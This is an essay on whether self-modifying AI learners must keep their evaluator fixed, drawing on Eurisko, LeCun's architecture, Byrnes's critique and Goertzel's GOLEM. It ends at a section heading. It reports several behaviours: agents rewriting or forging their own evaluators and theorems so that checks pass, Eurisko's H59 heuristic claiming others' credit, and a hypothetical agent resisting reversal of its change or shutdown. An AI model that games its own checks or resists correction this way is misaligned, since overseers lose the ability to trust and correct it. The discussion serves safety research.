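# Whether a self-modifying learner must keep some components fixed to avoid degenerate optima

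## Self-modifying learners and trivial solutions

A self-modifying learner is a system whose learning can change its code, goals, grading or search method as well as its answers. Most machine learning is narrower. For example, a chess program that trains on its own games changes its moves but cannot change what counts as a win. If it could also edit the routine that counts its wins, it would be a self-modifying learner.

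Self-modifying programs existed by 1983, when Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, which edited its own rules of thumb. Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots and coding assistants, have made the idea practical. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built around such models that use experience to make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows, and to the models themselves. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a self-evolving agent may have the same components as a static one, but differs in which of them it can modify on its own.

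The components that a self-modifying learner can change may include the one that measures its success, and making that measure easier to satisfy usually takes less work than getting better at the task. The question is whether some component has to stay fixed to prevent this, and if so, which one, what changes it must be protected from, and for how long.

### The parts of a learner

This section divides a learner into four parts. Its behaviour is whatever it does, such as making moves, answering questions or writing code. Its evaluator scores behaviour or proposed changes, and may be a utility function, a reward function, a test suite or a grader. Its search operator proposes changes and determines their size and frequency. Its memory holds what it has kept from earlier experience, such as data, notes or saved versions of itself.

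The textbook picture is similar. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their introduction to AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig divide a learning agent into a performance element that selects actions, a learning element that improves the performance element, a critic that evaluates how well the agent is doing, and a problem generator that suggests exploratory actions. The critic corresponds to the evaluator, and the learning element and problem generator together correspond to the search operator. The critic measures the agent against a performance standard, which Russell and Norvig say must be fixed. They place the standard conceptually outside the agent, because the agent must never adjust it to fit its own behavior.

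A learner that can change only its behaviour is doing ordinary learning. If it can change its memory, it decides what to store, rewrite or delete, so a coding agent that can prune its notes can also delete the record of its failures. If it can change its search operator, it can change how it makes later changes. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that selects its own training examples. It first uses a procedure that adjusts the selection rule according to failure counts, and later replaces that procedure with one that tries several candidate rules. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, study a neural network that can modify all of its own weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so what it learns and how it learns can both change.

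Learners differ in how much of themselves they can modify. In conventional machine learning, the learning rule stays as the designer set it. Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, revises part of that rule using a fixed procedure. Pu and colleagues hold the task objective and acceptance criteria constant even in their example of a fully recursive coding agent. They warn that once a system also revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may only reflect a change in what it measures.

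That last case is an open evaluator, and *L3M* (2026) contains an example. L3M is a framework for running agents that extend their own software, and its guarantees are theorems that a computer checks whenever the software builds. If an agent's change breaks a theorem, the build gives an error, but the agent can get a clean build by editing the theorem instead, either weakening its statement or adding an assumption.

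### Why the constant evaluator wins

Suppose a learner chooses both a behaviour b and an evaluator u to maximise u(b), where every evaluator gives scores between 0 and 1. If the learner can choose the constant evaluator c, which gives every behaviour a score of 1, then any behaviour paired with c is optimal. Maximising the score therefore no longer constrains behaviour, and even doing nothing is optimal.

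A degenerate optimum is a state in which a learner scores best by its own measure while doing nothing useful. Adopting a constant function as the evaluator is the most obvious way to reach one, but there are others. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that any policy (any rule for choosing actions) is optimal for some utility function, because one can be defined that gives full marks exactly when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen. A learner could therefore adopt an evaluator that gives different actions different scores but only rewards its existing habits, and a check that looked only for constant evaluators would miss it.

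The argument so far shows that useless behaviour is among the best choices, but not that it beats honest work. The two would tie if honest work already earned a perfect score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows that useless behaviour is strictly better when honest work falls short of that score. In the paper's model, a language model produces an answer and a grade for that answer, and the grade is its reward. It can always pair any answer with a grade of 1. Suppose that honest work earns at most r per step, with r below 1, and that future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Awarding itself 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step, and then doing whatever is best, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive whatever the value of γ. Better skills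 shrink the gap but do not close it as long as honest work earns less than a perfect score. The derivation assumes that the manipulating action is available in every state, and this is the assumption a designer can most easily target.

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for self-modification in the strict sense. They call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. For such an agent, changing its utility function to the constant 1 is optimal, whatever else it does in the world. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility to 1. Once it does so, it has nothing more to gain from chess, but it has a reason to stop anyone from reversing the change.

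For example, a learner might have ten days and an evaluator that counts solved puzzles. It can solve 6 puzzles a day, or it can rewrite the evaluator at the start to return 100 a day and solve none.

| Plan | Puzzles solved | Total reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work for 10 days | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite the evaluator | 0 | 1,000 |

The rewrite scores 1,000 against 60 under the future reading, but 0 against 60 under the present count. The ten days are the same in both comparisons, and only the evaluator differs. Under the future reading, the rewrite comes out ahead even if finding it takes a long search. A learner that solved nothing for nine days while looking for a way to change its evaluator, and found one on the tenth morning, would still score 100, compared with 60 for ten days of work without the rewrite.

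The 0 in the second comparison depends on a forecast that the learner will stop solving anything after the rewrite, because it will get its 100 either way. A learner that failed to foresee this, and assumed it would go on solving six a day, would find the two plans tied at 60 and might rewrite itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues show that such short-sighted agents are indifferent to modifying themselves, whereas agents that foresee the effect and judge it by their present goals act on those goals throughout.

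### Wireheading and its neighbours

This sort of shortcut is usually called wireheading, which in its broad sense means raising the measured score by acting on the measurement instead of the task. The word comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards.

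Authors define wireheading differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that people sometimes use the word for tampering with the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues reserve it for subverting the evidence or reward that reaches the agent from outside, and do not count it as self-modification. Accordingly, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, represent it as a "delusion function" between the true reward and the one the agent receives. An agent that alters its sensor to always report 1 makes this function constant. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, includes a grid with a special tile that lets an agent that steps on it replace all its later rewards with a number of about 10 to the power 16.

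The broad sense covers both routes, but the narrower distinction matters when choosing a repair. The puzzle learner could leave its counting routine unchanged and feed it a forged log of 100 solved puzzles a day. The reading would again be 1,000, and locking the evaluator's code would not prevent it.

A learner can also hack its reward without wireheading, that is, without tampering with the measurement. It exploits the gap between what the reward measures and what its designers intended. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Specifying the reward better would address this failure, but it would do little against a learner that can set its own reward.

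### A corrupted objective and a weakened search

Discussions of self-modification often conflate two ways it can leave a learner stuck. The learner may reach a degenerate optimum of a corrupted objective, as in the puzzle example. Or the objective may be sound, but the learner has weakened its own search and stops at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away.

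Suppose the puzzle learner cannot change its evaluator but can tune its own search. It solves 6 puzzles a day by a familiar method. Another method would solve 9 a day after two days of practice during which the learner solved none. Over ten days, the new method would solve 72 puzzles and the familiar one 60. But the learner solves six fewer puzzles on each day of practice, so if it keeps whichever search setting gives the best count on the following day, it will reduce exploration to zero and stay at 6 a day. This happens even though the learner has not cheated and its ten-day count of 60 is accurate.

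*Intelligent Agents*, by Russell and Norvig, includes a problem generator to prompt exploration, because a performance element left to itself would keep taking the actions that look best given what it already knows. Self-modification can also end exploration, even when the evaluator is protected. Everitt and colleagues warn that schemes which force an agent to explore typically lower its expected utility, so an agent that perfectly preserves its goals may still rewrite itself into one that does not explore.

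An outside observer can tell the two failures apart by keeping an independent count of solved puzzles. If the objective is corrupted, the evaluator's reading climbs but the count does not, whereas if the search is weakened, the two agree and both stay flat. A weakened search needs protected variation, such as a minimum step size or an archive of earlier, varied versions from which the search can restart. These repairs are harmful for a learner that can modify its evaluator, because a stronger search will find the constant function sooner. A corrupted objective needs some protection for the evaluator, or a different rule about which evaluator judges the future, but neither would help the learner that is stuck at six puzzles a day.

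Protection does not always prevent even the first failure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models a gate, the test that a proposed self-modification must pass before the learner keeps it. Any practical gate must finish checking in bounded time, so it scores only part of what a program might do. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which the learner never alters the gate, yet every accepted step raises the gate's score and lowers the true score.

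### Three senses of "fixed"

The claim that the evaluator must be fixed can mean any of three things, and an objection to one often does not apply to another.

In the strictest sense, a component is fixed if nobody ever changes it. Theory sometimes assumes such a component. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the self-modifying agents in some earlier papers rewrite their own programs but run them on "unalterable program execution hardware". Outside a formal model, very little is fixed in this sense, because engineers replace hardware and organisations revise their aims.

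In a weaker sense, a component is fixed if the learner's own updates cannot change it, even though its designers or some slower process can. This is enough for the performance standard in *Intelligent Agents*, which uses pain and hunger in animals as examples of hard-wired standards. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal needs an innate way of judging its actions if learning is to improve its chances of reproducing, and that this "motivation system" has to evolve along with the behaviour it judges. Hunger is then fixed for an individual animal but can change as the species evolves. Evidence that motivations evolve therefore counts against a standard that nobody can alter, but not against the claim that an individual learner should not alter its own.

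In the weakest sense, a fixed component is one that does not change during the update it guides. In the equations of Pu and colleagues, the learning rule retained from the last cycle governs the current change in behaviour, and a revised rule takes effect only in the next cycle. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to evaluators. Its system searches for better AI agents in periods called epochs. Within each epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades every agent that depends on it. Between epochs a challenger may replace the evaluator, but only if it scores higher on a criterion tied to a held-out set of cases with human or objective labels. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from different evaluators.

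Freezing the evaluator during each update stops the learner from choosing b and u together, which is where the core argument began, but it does not determine which u comes next. If the puzzle learner selects tomorrow's evaluator by how high tomorrow's reading will be, it can install the constant function overnight without ever changing an evaluator while it is in use. An evaluator fixed only in this weakest sense therefore also needs a rule for its replacement. In the system of Iacob and colleagues, that rule relies on labelled cases that the agents cannot edit, which are fixed in the second sense.

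### Four positions

The most direct answer is to put the evaluator out of the learner's reach, so that the learner can't replace it with a constant function. A second relies on the agent's own judgement, on the grounds that an agent that foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present goals has no reason to trade those goals for easier ones. A third relies on outer selection, a slower process outside the learner that keeps or discards whole learners by their results. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that without such pressure a sufficiently advanced system will simplify its own utility function and become inert. The fourth allows any part to change, including the evaluator, as long as other parts constrain it while it changes.

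## The case for keeping the evaluator out of the learner's reach

Lenat found a practical reason to protect the evaluator while working on Eurisko, a program that edits itself. In *EURISKO*, he explains that the program could originally modify every part of itself, including the records it used to rate its own rules. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries, so he eventually prevented the program from modifying a small part of itself.

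### How Eurisko rated its own rules

Eurisko was open to modification because its predecessor, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), had come to produce few good concepts. AM explored mathematics with several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM became less productive after its first 200 discoveries, with the share of good concepts among its finds falling from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM had started with sets and moved on to numbers, but its heuristics still suited sets. Eurisko was therefore designed to look for new heuristics in the same way that it looked for new concepts.

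Eurisko stores everything it works on, including its heuristics, as data in "units", which are records with named slots. A weapon's unit has slots for its type and range, and a heuristic's unit has slots for the conditions under which it applies and the actions it takes. Eurisko needs no separate class of rules about rules. For example, one heuristic recommends trying to generalise any operator that has often succeeded, and it can apply to other heuristics because they are also operators.

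Units also carry scores between 0 and 1000, and a unit can have two of them. In a space-war game, the unit for energy guns had a Worth score, which measured how useful the guns were on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could buy enough armour to be immune to them. The unit also had a MyWorth score, which measured how useful it had been to Eurisko itself, based on Eurisko's records of the computing time it had wasted and the number of fruitful ideas it had led to. That score fell from 500 to 400 after an attempt to draw analogies between energy guns and other weapons produced very little.

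Lenat gives an example of this rating system working as intended. Eurisko tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its preliminary relevance check much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before and ran no faster. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited ever changing the main connective in a slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The first prohibition and one other, in a modified form, became permanent. This kind of trial works only if the records correctly show which heuristic did what.

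Eurisko's control structure was also open to modification. The program ran three nested copies of a loop that selected work, carried it out and reviewed the result. The copies chose a topic, a task within the topic, and a heuristic to apply to the task. Because the loop was stored as units, Eurisko could explain what it was doing, notice when a supposedly quick test took longer than the thorough one it was meant to avoid, and detect when it might be in an infinite loop. But the original purpose was to let the program improve its own control code, and Lenat reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blames an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

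Eurisko broke its control code because it programmed badly. That is a reason to keep the control loop fixed, but it weakens as programs get better at programming. The reason to keep the evaluator fixed is different, because a learner with an incentive to corrupt its evaluator becomes more dangerous as its programming improves.

### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The researchers could not see why it scored so highly until they watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's version of the story, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in the slot that recorded their creator. In both versions it took credit for discoveries that other heuristics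 had made, much as parasitic rules in classifier systems, another rule-learning design, collect rewards that other rules have earned.

A simplified scoring rule shows why this works. Suppose that a heuristic's Worth is the average worth of the conjectures that list it as a discoverer. A heuristic credited only with its own work makes ten conjectures, three worth 900 and seven worth 200, so its average is 410. H59 adds its name to only the three good ones, so its average is 900 and it outranks the heuristic that made them, whose average includes the seven weaker conjectures. Under this rule, a heuristic credited only with its own work could not overtake H59, however good it was at discovery, unless it also stopped making mediocre conjectures.

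H59 forged the entries that the scoring procedure read and left the procedure itself unchanged, like the puzzle learner that feeds a false log to its intact counting routine. If Eurisko's designers had locked only the code that calculated Worth, H59 would still have reached 999. They also had to protect the record of who discovered what, or at least the code allowed to write to it.

Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, so a heuristic could edit any rule added to protect the list of discoverers as easily as it could edit the list itself. This included a rule that checked each claim of discovery against the history of what had run. Adding more rules to guard that one could make forgery more laborious, but heuristics could modify those rules too. Lenat writes that this kind of manipulation was particularly hard to prevent, and that he and his colleagues finally settled on a small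 "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not change.

The simplest case for a protected evaluator is that the chain of safeguards has to end in something the learner cannot write to. That part can be small, and Eurisko went on modifying its heuristics and slots. The procedure for changing its Worth scores and the evidence that procedure used had to stay out of reach. Individual scores still had to change for the program to learn anything, so the incident does not show that the whole evaluator must be fixed.

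Even a small protected level needs protection from more than deliberate edits. In another experiment, Eurisko worked on Lisp, the language it was written in, and arrived at the concept of atoms, Lisp's basic symbols. It could then overwrite storage attached to atoms and destroy the environment it was running in. Lenat says it was then hard to stop it from doing so. He does not connect this with H59, but it implies fairly directly that a rule against editing certain functions gives little security if the learner can damage the system that enforces the rule.

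### What a protected evaluator did not prevent

Lenat describes a second bug, unrelated to inflated scores. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem.

This was luck. If Eurisko had held fifty machine-made heuristics and worked through them in random order, it would on average have deleted 24 or 25 others before reaching the heuristic responsible. Protecting the scoring code would not have saved them, because the error lay in what Eurisko did to its memory. A stored copy of earlier heuristics would have been more useful. Johnson mentions another failure of this kind, in which a mutant heuristic did little except trigger itself repeatedly, trapping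 the program in an infinite loop. A time limit that the heuristic could not change would be the useful protection in that case.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament whose rules were outside the program, so no heuristic could have won by changing how the winner was decided. The game was Traveller, a war game in which players spend a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, drew lessons from the results and designed the fleet that won the American national tournament in 1981. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with heavy guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons.

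The rules nevertheless contained loopholes, and Eurisko found them. Under one rule, a hit to a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledges that most of what the program found concerned the fine structure of the rules and had little application to real naval design. That did not matter to him, since the aim was to win the tournament.

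The organisers then changed the rules for 1982, banning, among other things, the ship repairs that one of Eurisko's strategies depended on. Eurisko could not change the evaluator, but the organisers could close loopholes in it once they had seen them. Eurisko won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, using loopholes that the new rules had not closed.

Lenat also helped evaluate Eurisko's results. About every twelve hours of machine time, he went through them, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The program's heuristics could not edit his judgment, so part of the evaluation was always out of their reach. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. His involvement makes it hard to tell how much of the program's good behaviour came from its internal scores.

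### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Eurisko acquired its protected level as a repair, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, included the separation from the start in the architecture he proposed for an autonomous agent in 2022. The agent learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost comes from two modules. The intrinsic cost module measures basic discomforts and drives such as pain, hunger and curiosity, and it is immutable, so the agent's learning cannot alter it. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost.

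An agent needs the critic because a fixed intrinsic cost often rises only when it is too late to act. A robot that feels "hunger" only when its battery is nearly empty has no immediate reason to return to its charger while it still can. So the agent stores past situations with the intrinsic cost that followed them, and trains the critic to predict that cost from the situation. After enough experience, the critic assigns a high cost to being far from the charger with a low battery, although nobody wrote that rule into the intrinsic cost.

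This arrangement also addresses the problem of the constant evaluator. Suppose a situation leads to a later intrinsic cost of 8 half the time and 0 the other half. Training penalises the critic by the square of its error. If the critic always predicts 0, its average penalty is (64 + 0)/2, or 32. If it always predicts 4, its penalty is 16 in either case. Always predicting 0 does worse because training rewards accuracy and the critic can't change the true costs. If the intrinsic cost were also trainable, and training favoured whatever made the total cost low, having both modules always output zero would be a perfect solution. LeCun says he makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent this sort of "behavioral collapse" and uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

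The design requires only the source of the cost to stay fixed, while perception, the world model, the critic and the choice of actions can all improve. In August 2025 LeCun was still arguing for AI systems with hard-wired objectives and guardrails, which he compared to instincts and drives in animals.

### Byrnes on brains, and on what the cost should be

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the brain has a similar division. In his account, a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its useful content from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It produces drives such as hunger and pain and sends signals that train the learning subsystem. It corresponds roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost, and learned predictions of those signals correspond to the critic.

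Byrnes estimates that describing the human version of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of simplified code, perhaps a few thousand, but certainly not millions. A small innate component could therefore steer a very large learned one, which supports the claim that the part that must stay fixed can be small. However, he adds that nobody knows what those lines are.

Byrnes's account also explains why an agent with a fixed source of reward need not try to maximise that reward. He points out that he is not trying to get heroin, although it would presumably affect his innate drives strongly. A person who has never taken a drug judges plans by values learned from other experiences, which need not favour the drug. Similarly, a learner that could wirehead might not want to, at least until it has tried it. This is a weaker safeguard than removing the opportunity, because it depends on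 what the learner has experienced.

Byrnes accepts the separation between the cost and the critic, but in 2023 he objected to LeCun's proposal on the grounds that making the cost immutable does not determine what it should be. Some of the drives LeCun lists work against human control. An agent that minimises hunger has a reason to secure its energy supply, and to resist being switched off if that would leave it without one. Curiosity and the avoidance of pain create similar motives. Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even an apparently harmless aim, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it reasons to keep running and gather resources.

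LeCun also suggests drives that would make the agent care about people. Byrnes replies that the proposal describes these in only a few phrases and that nobody knows how to write them as code. In his own attempt to fill in the details, a robot records video, human raters label each frame by how well it fits a list of desirable and undesirable social situations, and engineers combine the labels into one score. The engineers then train a neural network to predict the score, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost module. The module is now immutable and contains a network meant to represent kindness.

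According to Byrnes, such an agent could still go badly wrong. It might strap people into beds and give them endless morphine, so that in their delirium they keep thanking it. It might learn that films of happy people also produce a good score, begin making its own, and discover that certain strange textures raise the score further. In both cases the network applies what it learned to situations very different from its training data, while the agent actively looks for situations that score well. The critic adds a second source of error. If it wrongly predicts a very low cost for an unusual plan, a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick that one.

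None of these failures requires the agent to modify the intrinsic cost module. In that respect they resemble the Traveller fleets more than H59, and making the module harder to modify would not prevent them. If the raters' labels contain a mistake, freezing the module can even make matters worse, because the mistake stays for as long as the agent runs and attacks on the evaluator's inputs can keep exploiting it.

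The examples are hypothetical, and Byrnes has to guess at how LeCun would build the social drives. He acknowledges that LeCun might well have something different in mind. He also recognises that the heroin argument can support the opposite conclusion, because the agent would not necessarily start by seeking out the extreme case. His objection establishes a fairly limited point, but one that is hard to avoid. An unalterable cost prevents one kind of failure, and whether the agent then behaves well depends on the content of the cost.

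### Can an immutable cost read changing inputs?

Readers who discussed the objection online raised a problem with immutability itself. One of them corrected Byrnes's description of the design, saying that the intrinsic cost module receives the internal variables that the perception module and the world model use to represent a situation, not raw sensory data. Byrnes answered that he had thought of this and that it made the design more puzzling, because those variables change as the agent keeps learning, while the module that reads them is supposed to stay the same.

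A fixed cost module can stop measuring what it originally measured, even though its code stays the same. Suppose the perception module describes every scene with two numbers, the first for how much people are smiling and the second for how bright the room is. The cost module gives a lower cost when the first number is higher. Further training then swaps the order of the two numbers. The agent perceives just as well as before, because the rest of the system has adjusted to the new order. But the cost module still reads the first number, so it now rewards bright rooms.

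The problem has several possible solutions, each with a drawback. The designers could freeze the perception module as well, but then the agent could never learn to see better. They could retrain the cost module whenever perception changes, but then it would no longer be immutable, and they would need some other fixed standard to retrain it against. Or they could give the cost module sensors that bypass the learned variables. Byrnes describes something like this in the brain, where the brainstem has sensory pathways that do not depend on what the cortex has learned. This works well for pain or a sweet taste, but it is much harder to see how a simple fixed circuit could recognise that a person is being treated well.

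The other replies dealt mainly with how to build the social drives. One reader suggested training a system to predict text and video, then asking it how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes objected that a system trained only to predict the next video frame cannot answer questions. Another reader proposed feeding such a system's internal representations to a simple classifier trained on a modest number of videos labelled with people's feelings. Byrnes said his own version already allowed for this. He considered good training practice well understood, and thought the hard part was that the agent will seek out situations unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

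The reader who suggested predicting human feelings also had a reservation: if the module were immutable after deployment, they would want many separate AI systems to share power, presumably because nobody could correct a mistake in any one of them. This objection applies only if the engineers, as well as the agent, are unable to change the module. If the engineers could change it, however, the agent would have a reason to care what they do.

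Another participant doubted that the modules would stay separate in practice. The part that chooses actions could develop values of its own, and the world model could start doing some of the planning, however the designers had labeled them. Byrnes defended the labels, arguing that even if each module is an uninterpretable mass of numbers, it helps to know where it is stored, what it does and how the system updates it. That seems right for protection, since engineers can lock a module only if they know where it is, but it does not guarantee that the locked module contains all of the system's values.

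### GOLEM

LeCun's design fixes the source of the cost and leaves the rest to learning. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher behind the OpenCog project, describes a system called *GOLEM* (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) that can replace its own operating program and even its method of searching for programs (Goertzel, 2014). To allow this, GOLEM fixes more of the machinery around the goal than LeCun's design does. It is a "meta-architecture" because it can wrap around many different AI systems, which serve as its starting point.

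The design closely follows one that Goertzel had sketched in a 2010 blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The name came from a Chinese friend, who remarked that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. The Goal Evaluator plays the parent's role. The post divides the system as follows.

| Component | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
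|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible future worlds, including the system's own future programs | No |
| Historical Repository | Stores past states, actions and information about the environment | It adds entries |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to a given world | Yes |
| Tester | Scores Predictors by how well they would have predicted the past | No |
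| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given objective | Yes |
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Yes |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches and divides resources between them | No |

Goertzel's later summary, in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), lists the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the Historical Repository as potentially fixed. The repository's contents must grow because they record the system's experience.

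The Searcher finds candidates for a new Operating Program. For each candidate P, the Predictor estimates the probability of every possible future world W, and the Goal Evaluator gives W a score G(W). The Metaprogram adopts the candidate with the highest expected score, which is the sum over all worlds W of G(W) times the probability of W given P.

The search for better ways of searching works similarly. The Metaprogram uses the current Searcher to look for a new one, and scores each candidate by the quality of the programs it finds, as estimated by the Predictor. If a candidate is better, it replaces the current Searcher and is used to find the next one. The search operator can therefore improve without limit in principle, while the procedure for accepting improvements stays the same. A fixed algorithm also adjusts how computing resources are divided among the three searches.

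Goertzel calls a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. The 2021 summary also requires the system to radically improve its general intelligence while keeping its initial goals. A system that preserved its goals by never changing anything would satisfy only the earlier definition.

Goertzel argues that GOLEM would be steadfast because its goal includes preserving the meta-architecture. The Goal Evaluator gives a low score to any future in which the system has dismantled the Tester, the Metaprogram or the Goal Evaluator itself. The system selects programs by their expected score, so it should reject those that would lead to such a future. In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel assumes that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. He conjectures that a proof is possible under these assumptions but does not give one, and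 in the 2014 paper he calls his argument "informal but careful".

A reader of the blog post objected that the first thing to prove was that such a system would not wirehead itself. Goertzel replied that it could wirehead itself only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator. A proof that these stay the same would therefore rule out wireheading. This is a better answer than it would have been for Eurisko, because the Goal Evaluator scores possible worlds rather than the system's readings of them. A forged sensor reading does not make the world better, so a correct evaluator gives it no credit. But Goertzel assumes that the system knows which world its actions will produce.

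That knowledge has to come from the Predictor, so the argument depends on how accurate its predictions are. Suppose that the Goal Evaluator gives 1 to a world in which the system has achieved its goal with the architecture intact, and 0 to any other. Program A has a 70% chance of success, and the Predictor estimates this correctly. Program B has a 30% chance, because it will usually damage the Metaprogram by accident, but the Predictor estimates 90%. The system therefore adopts B and will probably lose the architecture, even though the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody has tampered with the hardware.

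The Tester is supposed to prevent this by checking each Predictor against the past. But if no earlier program ever damaged the Metaprogram, the repository contains no case that would expose the error. Two Predictors might make the same predictions for every past case but completely different ones for Program B, and the Tester would have no basis for choosing between them. This is a particular problem for a system meant to become radically more intelligent, since its new programs will be unlike its old ones.

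Improving the search makes the problem worse. The system scores a Searcher by the programs it finds, and scores those programs by how well the Predictor expects them to perform. A Searcher that is good at finding programs the Predictor overrates will therefore score higher than one that finds programs that are actually moderately good. The fixed Tester partly limits this, because failures eventually enter the repository and count against the Predictor, but only if the failed program has left the Tester and the repository intact.

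Physical protection would remove part of this dependence. If the Operating Program cannot write to the Metaprogram, the system does not need to foresee every way the Operating Program might alter it. Goertzel both hard-wires the key components and makes preserving them a goal. The goal matters most for a system that can act on the outside world, because it might obtain new hardware or persuade someone to change the old.

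### Who sets the goals, and for how long

A Goal Evaluator that has to be right about every possible future must be very capable, which suggests building it as a learning system too. Goertzel considers this in *Chinese Parent Theorem*. If the Goal Evaluator had the same architecture as the system it supervises, it would need another evaluator to set its goals, a "Chinese Grandparent", and that one might need another. He concludes that the series has to end in something built differently, such as a human, a piece of hard-wired code, or a procedure for combining many people's wishes. Eurisko's rules for checking rules ended in protected code for the same reason.

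Goertzel also says that preserving a formally defined goal is probably not the hardest part, provided the system accepts some fairly limited restrictions on self-modification. He finds it harder to build a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping the spirit of the original, which he calls "very subjective", even when its details must be dropped. Like Byrnes, he ends up with a protected component whose content nobody knows how to specify, though he worries about keeping that content right over time rather than getting it right at the start.

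Another reader, Bob Mottram, thought the whole approach was mistaken, because any goal more elaborate than survival would eventually break down in a complex, changing environment. Goertzel largely agreed about the long run but defended the design for the medium term. He said it might hold an advanced AI to humanity's collective goals long enough for people, including those who defined the Goal Evaluator, to change gradually along with the AI. On this view, the evaluator is out of the learner's reach for a period, while people continue to revise it.

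He has since shown more interest in systems whose goals can change. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes a passage in which he considers a version of GOLEM that can update its own goals. Some theorists expect such a system to end in wireheading or megalomania. He sees no rational reason to believe this, and his intuition is that it would more likely become compassionate. The proof by Everitt and colleagues about hedonistic agents gives at least one reason to expect wireheading, but only if the system judges each future by the goals it will have then. Whether an updating GOLEM would do that depends on its rule for accepting new goals, and it would tend towards compassion only if that rule favoured compassion.

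In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) wants systems that can upgrade their software and hardware in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen, while preserving certain critical invariants. Metagoals, or goals about how a system's goals may change, would either keep those goals stable or let them evolve at a moderate pace.

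## The case that an agent judging by its present goals will protect them

Goertzel's GOLEM protects its goal with hard-wired parts and a goal of keeping them. The second answer to the problem of self-modification relies on the goal alone. An agent has to judge a change to its goals by some standard, and if it uses its present goals, the change will usually look like a loss. Suppose an agent wants to plant trees and could rewrite itself to be satisfied with anything. It predicts that the rewritten agent would plant no trees, so it rejects the rewrite even though its goal isn't hard-wired.

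Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The tree-planting agent has the same reason to keep its tree counter accurate as to keep its goal, because a false count would lead it to plant fewer trees. Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. His argument is informal, and the mathematical versions show that the conclusion depends heavily on how the agent makes its judgement.

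### The Gödel machine

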